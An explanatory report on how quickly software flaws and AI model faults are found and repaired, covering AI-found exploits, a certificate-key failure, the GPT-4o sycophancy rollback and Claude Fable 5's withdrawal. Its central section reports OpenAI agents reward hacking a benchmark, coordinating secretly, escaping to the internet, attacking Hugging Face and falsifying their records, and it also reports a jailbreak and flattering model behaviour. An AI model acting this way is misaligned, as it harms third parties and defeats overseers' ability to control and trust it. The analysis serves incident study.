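However, a flaw gets onto the list only after somebody has exploited it, so the list can't help the first victims. It helps later ones if the attack spreads slowly enough for them to act, but they may have little time. In February 2026 CISA listed a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI research agent had found. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), one group exploited it within four days of its publication and five more within seven days.

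### What Google reported in September and November

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast software flaws are found and exploited. The evidence on discovery is stronger. The number of new flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of that difference to researchers aiming their AI agents at sensitive software.

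Attackers used about 18 flaws a month in those eight months (141 in total), up from about 10.5 a month in 2025 (127 in total). Zero-days rose only from 8 a month to 11. If both counts cover the same flaws, attacks on already patched flaws rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7, which accounts for most of the increase. Attackers getting faster at turning patches into exploits would produce this pattern. An AI system that starts from a patch also has far less to read than one that searches a whole program for a new flaw.

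But Google said only that it was "possible" attackers were using AI this way, and a few busy criminal groups could have produced the same counts. The counts are also small enough for a single campaign to change them noticeably. August alone had 22 zero-days.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) has more direct evidence. Investigators found a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It ran a system they named exploit_agent, which examined newly released patches around the clock and attacked websites that had not installed them, without a person approving each attack. Google had not seen this before. The server also held data stolen from victims, and its records suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education sites.

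Google did not say how many organisations the system had broken into. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google also did not establish that the system's own exploits had produced the stolen data. The discovery therefore shows that someone has automated the whole sequence, but not how well it works.

In late August, two flaws in office printer-management software became public. Security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day, and within four days an attacker, probably also using AI, was attacking hundreds of organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The FBI reported that in some intrusions, attackers using a free AI hacking kit went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level control in under three hours.

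These attackers mostly do familiar things faster. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, says in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) that they are still mostly going after known, unfixed problems. Their tools also make a lot of noise that defenders can detect, and sometimes invent targets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google expects sophisticated attacks with no human involvement within three to six months. It also expects the tools to become harder to detect.

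### How defenders shorten each step

Defenders have tried to shorten every stage from the first report of a flaw to the installation of its patch, but each way of saving time has a drawback.

**Disclosure deadlines.** Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make the 90-day deadline normal. It used to wait another 30 days before publishing the details if the maker patched in time. Under its new policy, it publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw in every case. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, a slower version of the cut Anthropic makes in January 2027. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year, and it thinks defenders should assume that attacks begin as soon as a patch appears.

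Under the new policy, if a maker releases a patch on day 85, its users have five days to install it before the details become public, instead of 30. If attackers can work out the flaw from the patch within a day, the lost 25 days protected users only from less capable attackers. The harm is greater when a maker can't finish a patch in 30 days and the details are published anyway.

When several organisations have to prepare for a flaw, they often agree on an embargo, a date before which nobody will publish. Two embargoes failed within a month in late 2026. Details of two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web, leaked ahead of their October date, and the PHP team rushed out its release. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the embargo ended. On 17 November Calif, the firm that found the PHP flaws, published details of a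 Java flaw early because they had leaked too. Oracle and the OpenJDK project, which maintain Java, released fixes the same afternoon.

Embargoes become riskier as more people join them. If each of 20 parties has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents add to the problem because they can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit before the embargo ends. Open-source projects are especially exposed, since the repaired code may be visible before the release that contains it. A shorter embargo leaves less time for a leak, but also less time for people to prepare.

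**AI-written patches.** Help Net Security's *Week in review* reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers finish reviewing and testing them. Customers get the patches sooner, but they risk installing one that doesn't work or that opens a new gap, as one of the changes that Anthropic's scanner recommended to curl would have done. The offer makes most sense for a flaw that attackers are already using, because the known danger of waiting may then outweigh the risk of a bad patch.

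The OpenSSH team used to save up its fixes and release them together, but it will now release more often because other people keep finding the same flaws. A finished fix waits about 15 days on average if a project releases monthly, and three or four days if it releases weekly. But weekly releases also give system owners four times as many updates to test and install. Owners who still update monthly get no benefit and may be worse off, since attackers can study each weekly release before those owners install it.

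On 9 November CISA added an OpenSSH flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to patch it. India's cybersecurity agency asks organisations to fix actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. Deadlines like these let organisations decide in advance whether to interrupt normal work to install a patch.

They also leave less time for testing. Experts and US officials think rushed patches are behind a recent series of outages at airlines, banks and workplaces, according to a Reuters report that Hackaday cites. The best-documented outage in November had a different cause. Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service, failed worldwide on 12 and 13 November because of a fix that Microsoft had installed on its own servers in July. The fix worked for more than three months before extra traffic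 exposed its fault, and a few more days of testing on the same small machines would probably not have found it. During the outage, a hotel pool in Germany received too much chlorine, the email alarm never arrived, and four guests went to hospital.

**Automatic updates.** If a device installs patches by itself, its owner can't forget or postpone them. This is usually the right choice for home users, since few of them would test a patch anyway. But a bad or malicious update reaches everybody just as quickly. In November an attacker planted malicious code in files that the website-testing company Optimizely supplies to its customers. The customers' pages load the current version of these files on every visit, so the code reached the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN, and by one estimate ran in about 34 million page visits. Two releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building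 AI agents also contained code that stole developers' passwords and access keys. In such cases, people who update late are safer.

A compromise is to update a small share of machines first and the rest a day or so later. This catches faults that show up immediately but gives attackers about another day. It would not have caught the problem with Microsoft's July fix.

### The eMudhra keys, April 2025 to November 2026

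When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate that a company called a certificate authority has signed with a secret key. Browsers and other programs come with a list of authorities they accept. Anyone who learns an authority's key can forge a certificate for any website, and every program that accepts that authority will also accept the forgery unless it makes further checks.

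In April 2025 eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, rehearsed moving its keys to new facilities in the United States and Europe. Its own script read the keys back incorrectly and cut them short. Staff didn't compare the results with the originals, and eMudhra created eight certificates from the damaged keys. Each key should have been a random number more than 100 digits long. One was 4, and the largest was 237. Anyone could work out the keys from the public certificates.

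In June 2025 eMudhra noticed signatures that didn't match its certificates, which could have led it to find the error. The weak keys stayed in place and passed two rounds of audits. In October 2026 a researcher known only as Wayne used each of the eight keys to sign the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" and sent the signatures to the browser makers. Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours, and Mozilla blocked them in Firefox in under three hours.

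Several things made this quick. The signed messages proved the problem, because only someone with the keys could have produced them. Google and Mozilla can each decide which authorities their browsers accept without eMudhra's consent. They can also send a new block list directly to running browsers, so users had nothing to install.

Elsewhere the same repair depended on many people. The makers of the Go programming language changed its standard library to reject the eight bad keys, but a program written in Go gets that protection only when somebody rebuilds it with the new version. The maintainers of Python, Java, curl and most versions of Linux released new lists of accepted authorities, which owners then had to install. Apple's built-in copies of curl and git don't check whether an authority has withdrawn a certificate, so Mac users needed a manual workaround.

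The browsers also needed the block least. They expect new certificates to appear in public logs, and those logs contained no forged ones, so Hackaday concluded that modern browsers had never been at risk. Other software has no comparable record, and nobody can say whether someone found the keys earlier and used them there. Even for the browsers, the two or three hours of repair began only after the gap had been open and unnoticed for about 18 months. Halving the repair time would have saved about an hour, while comparing the keys once in April 2025 would have prevented the whole episode.

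On 7 November 2026 eMudhra withdrew eight more keys that it had earlier called unaffected, because it could not show that its staff had handled them properly. Ubuntu has since begun adding browser-style checks to the rest of its operating system, starting with curl, and plans to cover OpenSSL in version 27.04. Cameras and other appliances depend on their makers for updates, and some will probably accept the original eight keys for as long as they run.

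## One agent's cheat reaches 1,200 others: OpenAI's test runs of July 2026

Criminal groups that want to exploit a newly patched flaw usually have to work out how themselves or buy a working exploit. Copies of one AI model can share a trick more easily. Suppose a thousand copies take the same exam and one finds a way to get full marks without answering the questions. Others may rediscover the trick because they have the same weights and are stuck on the same questions, much as separate searchers rediscovered the same software flaws. The first copy can also pass the trick to others running at the same time, if any channel connects them. If the exam is part of training, the high mark changes the weights, so every later copy is more likely to cheat from the start.

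Each route needs a different repair. Closing a channel stops messages, but other copies can still find the same trick until someone closes the gap. A habit in the weights remains after both repairs, until the developer retrains or withdraws the model. All three routes probably played a part in an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### Finding the same trick separately

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was an internal research model trained to persist with a task for a very long time. Both took ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to build a working exploit for it. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

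Some of the tasks have no solution. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever answered 198 of the tasks (22%) correctly. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Many copies therefore had the same reason to look for another way to pass, at about the same time.

There is some direct evidence that agents made the same discoveries independently. On 9 July one agent gained control of an off-limits part of the test system, and later that night a second agent independently got the same access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also reports that the agent that started the main message board did not know that others had begun a smaller one about five hours earlier.

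Rediscovery is likely when there are many copies. If 10,000 agents are stuck and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to contact the others, about ten will try, and the chance that none does is about 0.005%. Stopping any one of the ten would make little difference. But the two boards are weaker evidence of independent discovery than they seem, because earlier training had probably made these agents more likely to start a board.

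### From one message to 1,200 agents

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The table combines their account with OpenAI's, with times in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
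|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One posted the first request for help to other agents, during training | |
| 26 May | Some reached the open internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using a message board | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Their heavy activity knocked out a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the flaw it had found and erased the messages |
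| 7 July | The first new runs began | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again at 00:06, and the main board opened at 23:00 | |
| 9 July | Agents confirmed a cheat that worked on any task | |
| 10 July | One posted working Hugging Face login details | |
| 11 July | They first broke into Hugging Face at 04:38 | |
| 12 July | Many agents stopped at about 01:30 | |
| 13 July | The board's totals reached about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files | Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out |
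| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably the attackers |

The two accounts give different start times for the main board, probably because they refer to different events. OpenAI's chronology puts the first entry at 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues put the first message at 23:00, and found that the founding agent had discovered it could write to the shared space seven hours before it first addressed other agents.

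In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, about one every nine seconds. The number of agents doubled roughly every half hour on average, and at that pace it would have reached 1,200 before 4:30 a.m. Instead, only 23 more joined in the next three hours, probably because most of the agents that were stuck and looking in the right place had already found the board. The number rose again when OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July, so the group's final size depended partly on how many agents people chose to start.

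An agent proposed the general cheat within an hour of the board's opening. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a short summary of the full investigation that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. A cheat that works on every task is useful to any agent that reads about it, and the finder lost nothing by posting it because the agents weren't competing for a limited number of passes.

From what they had read about the benchmark, the agents expected the scoring to check for and reject answers obtained with the cheat, so they spent the next few days looking for a way to make the cheat pass. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have had perfect scores on the first night. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the same task as the founder but a much larger budget took over the founder's notes and began handing out work. It sent nearly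 a fifth of all assignments on 9 July. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the others.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. The investigators say the agents were looking for information about the scoring, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made answers. At 04:38 on 11 July an agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and 26 minutes later the credentials it had obtained were on the board. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90% by the afternoon. About 700 agents joined in all, and they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack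 on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds over four and a half days.

Agents could benefit from each other's work without running at the same time. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access.

Fast sharing did not always mean fast progress. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, but they also found duplicated work and conflicts, and they are unsure how much of the coordination helped. Most of the effort went into finding a general method of fooling the scoring, and no agent on the board had found one by 13 July. Sharing more clearly helped in the attack on Hugging Face, where agents could immediately build on what others had obtained.

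### How long people took

OpenAI had several warnings before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the sightings in late May and the June alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. Responders knew about the board on 27 June, but when the shared service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incidents either did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

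A rebuilt version of the service came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again 47 hours later through a different flaw. The tests were paused for much of that time. The earliest agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 on 7 July, so the repair may have held for only about three hours of testing.

OpenAI learned of the attack when the victim, Hugging Face, announced it on 16 July. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's internal systems, and the investigation found Hugging Face credentials. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them.

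The main board gathered its first 53 agents in three hours. OpenAI began to stop the tests about 259 hours after the board's first message, or 86 times as long. From the alert of 27 June, the delay was 22 days, or about 180 times as long. The 22-day delay is probably the better measure of OpenAI's response speed, because by 27 June responders had already seen agents communicating and could have stopped the run.

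Almost all of the delay was time spent noticing the problem and judging how serious it was. Staff did not need any other organisation's agreement to act. They began shutting the tests down five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and by the next day they had blocked ExploitGym throughout the company.

Hugging Face responded faster than OpenAI had. The attackers' last recovered action came about 58 hours after the first break-in, roughly five times as long as the agents had needed to turn most of the board towards the attack. Hugging Face had stronger evidence of harm than OpenAI had in June, and it used AI to look for signs of intrusion in its security data. AI agents later analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The company ran an openly available model on its own machines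 because the first commercial models it tried had refused the work. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker.

Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know what it was.

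Since then, OpenAI has tried to settle in advance when to stop. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test kept running unless somebody made a case for stopping it. The new procedure will also interrupt some harmless work.

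Even a one-hour response would have left little or no margin in July, because an agent posted the general cheat within an hour of the board's opening. It would still have been fast enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which started more than two days later. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it can test that claim only in hindsight, on a case it already understands.

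California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes a later, similar test in a lawsuit he filed on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, he alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is right, OpenAI has cut the time it takes to notice a problem from weeks to minutes, and the slowest step is now the human decision to intervene. No court has yet tested the allegations. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents and made 27 public. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesman replies that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

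Reporting rules also have a gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the internal model that did most of the work, so regulators may have no right to a report about it.

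### What the investigation could not settle

The figures for the board come from an investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. They were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its response or how training had shaped the agents, so most of what is known about those comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text, but they state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the internal model, so they could not repeat the July test with one condition changed.

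OpenAI also supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts (records of what an agent did and its written reasoning). It had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it chose most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the main board. The data can therefore show that most agents that joined the board went on to join the attack, but not what an average agent would do if it came across the board. They also don't show whether the internal model was more inclined to take part than GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal model accounted for about 95% of the activity, but OpenAI may also have run many more copies of it.

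The material was far too long to read, so the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, though copies of that model had taken part in the incident. They caught the analysis agents in several mistakes and worried that these agents described the behaviour too charitably. About 7% of the transcripts also contain false entries planted by the agents under study. Those the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would be harder to find. These problems matter more for the account of the agents' motives than for the main counts, which would have to be wrong by a very large factor for people to have been faster than the agents.

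### How training turns a shortcut into a habit

OpenAI deleted the old messages on 6 July, but this did not undo the effects of earlier training on the models. Willison dates the start of the persistent model's training to 11 June, when the model could still reach messages from earlier agents. OpenAI confirms that the agents that found a new way to communicate on 8 July came from a model it had trained while the earlier board existed.

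Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. The model attempts a task many times, and the attempts differ because its outputs are partly random. A scoring program gives each attempt a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The cycle repeats with the adjusted model across a very large number of tasks.

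Suppose one task has a loophole, and the model uses it in one attempt out of 1,000. At least one attempt has a 63% chance of using it in a batch of 1,000, and is almost certain to in a batch of 10,000. The scoring program gives that attempt full marks, so the adjustment makes the model more likely to use the loophole next time.

In a simple model, each round of training multiplies the odds that an AI takes the shortcut by e^(η(S − H)). S is the average reward for the shortcut, H is the average reward for an honest attempt, and η (eta) sets how strongly each round changes the AI. Suppose the shortcut always earns 1, honest attempts always earn 0, and η is 0.69, which makes the odds double each round. The shortcut then goes from 0.1% of attempts to about half after ten rounds and 99% after 17. If honest attempts earn 1 half the time, the shortcut takes 20 rounds to reach half. If they always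 earn 1, the shortcut has no advantage and its share stays at 0.1%.

Models learn to cheat fastest on broken or impossible tasks, because honest work on them earns no reward. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but trains at too large a scale to make sure that every task has an intended solution.

The model above treats each task separately, but the AI uses the same weights for every task. An adjustment that makes the AI better at getting round one broken tool may also make it more likely to probe for weaknesses whenever a tool fails. Every copy running on the new weights would then have this tendency without receiving any message, and so would later versions that the company develops from them.

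After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of recorded attempts from training and testing and found that agents had already been getting around limits set for them. One agent was asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, submitted an exact copy and received a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, through an interface that couldn't set the time. It gained more control of the system than it was meant to have and changed the time there. OpenAI reports that models received rewards in cases like these, which can reinforce the behaviour.

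Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the July model. In one of those runs, agents probed parts of the system outside their task more often as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks legitimate teamwork training was part of the cause. It had rewarded agents for cooperating through an official tool, and they carried the habit over to places where they had no permission to cooperate.

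These findings show that the rewards and the habit went together, and the mechanism is well understood, but they don't measure how much of the July behaviour the rewards caused. A model that becomes more capable in training will also find more gaps, even if it is no more inclined to use them. Separating the two effects would require comparing the model with one that had the same training except for the rewarded exploits, and OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison. The July runs were tests, which don't change the weights, so no copy gained anything from a high score. Hundreds of agents still worked for days to get one, which is easier to explain if they had learned in training to pursue scores.

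Anthropic has come closer to testing the cause directly, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that draws on Fortune and The New York Times. Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its training tasks. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in a cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, but Anthropic knowingly rewarded the use of loopholes, which a company would not do in ordinary training. The result is therefore better evidence that the habit can spread to new situations than of how often it does.

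Financiarul also describes an analysis of the July scoring by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the cheating. If a pass is worth 1 and both kinds of failure are worth 0, cheating has a higher expected score than admitting failure whenever it has any chance of working. With a penalty of 1 for being caught, this is true only if cheating works more than half the time, and with a penalty of 4, more than 80% of the time.

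But a penalty in training applies only to the cheating that the scoring detects. Undetected cheating still earns the full reward, so a strong penalty combined with weak detection can teach a model to hide its cheating better. The agents in July already had some of this tendency. At least 20% of those in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and in every case examined the aim was to deceive the automatic scoring, not people. Removing a loophole is therefore safer than punishing its use, although somebody has to find the loophole first.

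People may be slow to do that. According to Fortune, as relayed by Financiarul, the companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and depend on other AI models to set them up and watch them. The people in charge can see the scores going up, but a learned shortcut raises the score just as a real improvement does. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks (ways of scoring well that the designers did not intend) that it has observed. That leaves out any it hasn't observed, and OpenAI found the examples above only when it searched its old records after an attack on another company.

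In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that customers' agents run with, and their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This required no retraining, but because the weights are unchanged, it protects only the copies that run with those instructions. The July agents ran without them.

Withdrawing the model removes the habit along with everything else the model can do. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with this family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the July model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the family still in light use and shut that down too. Few people inside OpenAI used these models and no customers did, so withdrawing them was much easier than withdrawing the faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025.

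## Fixing every copy at once: the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and OpenAI took a faulty version of its GPT-4o model out of service in about a day. Few institutions can enforce a change that fast. A tax authority that changes a rule has to wait for millions of taxpayers to learn about it and then check whether they comply. A software maker usually has to wait for owners to install its patch. A company that hosts an AI model controls the servers that every conversation passes through, so it can make a central update, a single change after which every instance runs the new version. Copies of a model have the same faults because they share weights, which also lets the provider repair them all together.

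A provider that can put a fix into effect within hours still has to notice the fault and decide how to respond. The GPT-4o case is unusually good evidence of how long those steps take, because OpenAI published two explanations of it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared while the company was finishing the rollback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May.

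### What the update changed

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek people's approval instead of giving them good answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring responses to the quirks of the people who judge those responses. After the April update, GPT-4o flattered its users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had retrained the model with several weighted reward signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-up is often a useful proxy for a good answer, but people sometimes prefer agreement to correction.

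The same update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose honest answers score 10 points higher than flattering ones, and each of three changes adds 4 points to flattering answers. With one change, honest answers lead by 6 points, and with two they lead by 2. With all three, flattering answers lead by 2, and training starts to make them more common. Testing each change separately would miss this. OpenAI gave no measurement of how much the thumbs signal contributed, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

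### What the tests and the testers found

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also compared the new version with the old one by giving it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

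That trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's preferences between two answers, and how much they used the product. It had the same flaw as the training signal, since a model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a test that measures approval. Its good result was therefore weak evidence that the update was safe.

Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because the trial users liked it. It later called this "the wrong call," which is easier to say in hindsight. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates and most of those turn out fine, stopping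 every one would block many good updates. OpenAI did not say how often its testers raise such doubts.

### From release to rollback

The dates below come from OpenAI's second account, except for the last row. That row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which reported the news from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

| Date (2025) | What happened | Stage |
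|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI started releasing the update | Fault reaches users |
| Friday 25 April | The release reached everyone | Noticing |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday saw that the model was misbehaving | Noticing |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions | Deciding, then a partial repair |
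| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version | Enforcing |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finished for free users overnight, and Altman expected it to finish for paying users later that day | Enforcing |

Users were exposed to the update for about five days. OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem, hours at most to decide on a rollback, and about a day to restore the old version. It could decide quickly because it needed nobody else's consent and already had an earlier version to return to. It spread the rollback over 24 hours to keep the service stable.

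The fault had also spread in about a day. OpenAI delivered the new version to everyone through the same channel it later used for the repair, so sharing among copies played no part in the spread.

The rollback removed the faulty version but did not improve the proxy behind it. To address that, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them.

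### How long each kind of repair takes

Providers have several ways to change a hosted model, and the fastest ones tend to be crude.

| Tool | What changes | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The text a model receives before every conversation | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Hours |
| Rollback | The weights, which return to an earlier version | GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 24 hours |
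| Filter | A separate, smaller model that blocks or redirects requests and answers | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Under three weeks |
| Retraining | The weights, through further training | GPT-4o's five major updates | About ten weeks between updates |
| Withdrawal | Users' access to the model | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Under five hours |

OpenAI gave the model new instructions on the Sunday night to reduce much of the harm while it prepared the rollback. Retraining can remove a habit from the weights, which instructions don't do, but it takes longer and may change other behaviour. The ten weeks in the table is an average over GPT-4o's first year, and an urgent retraining could be much quicker.

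A filter can take longer to adjust than to switch on. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, because it feared that Fable 5 could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts, preparing new training data and retraining it. The new version, released 59 days after the launch, cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic says that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Launching with a broad one meant that legitimate users' biology questions also went to the weaker model until the update.

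### Who withdrew Claude Fable 5, and why

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations for defensive security work and opened Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, to the public. It released both on 9 June 2026 and switched both off on 12 June.

The order came from the US Department of Commerce, an official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, it relied on a 2018 export-control law and required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not cover American users,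 but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the result a recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people."

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a method of getting a model past its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies called officials, according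 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The government had already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models when the report arrived. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak was probably the trigger for the order but only part of the reason for it.

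Accounts of the final hours differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Someone at Anthropic said that a call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to do so, without details of the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. One letter to one company was enough, whereas a government that wants to stop people using an ordinary product has to deal with every shop and owner.

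Withdrawing the models took less than five hours, but Anthropic and the government needed 18 days to agree on what would count as a repair. Senior Anthropic staff went to Washington that weekend, and by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

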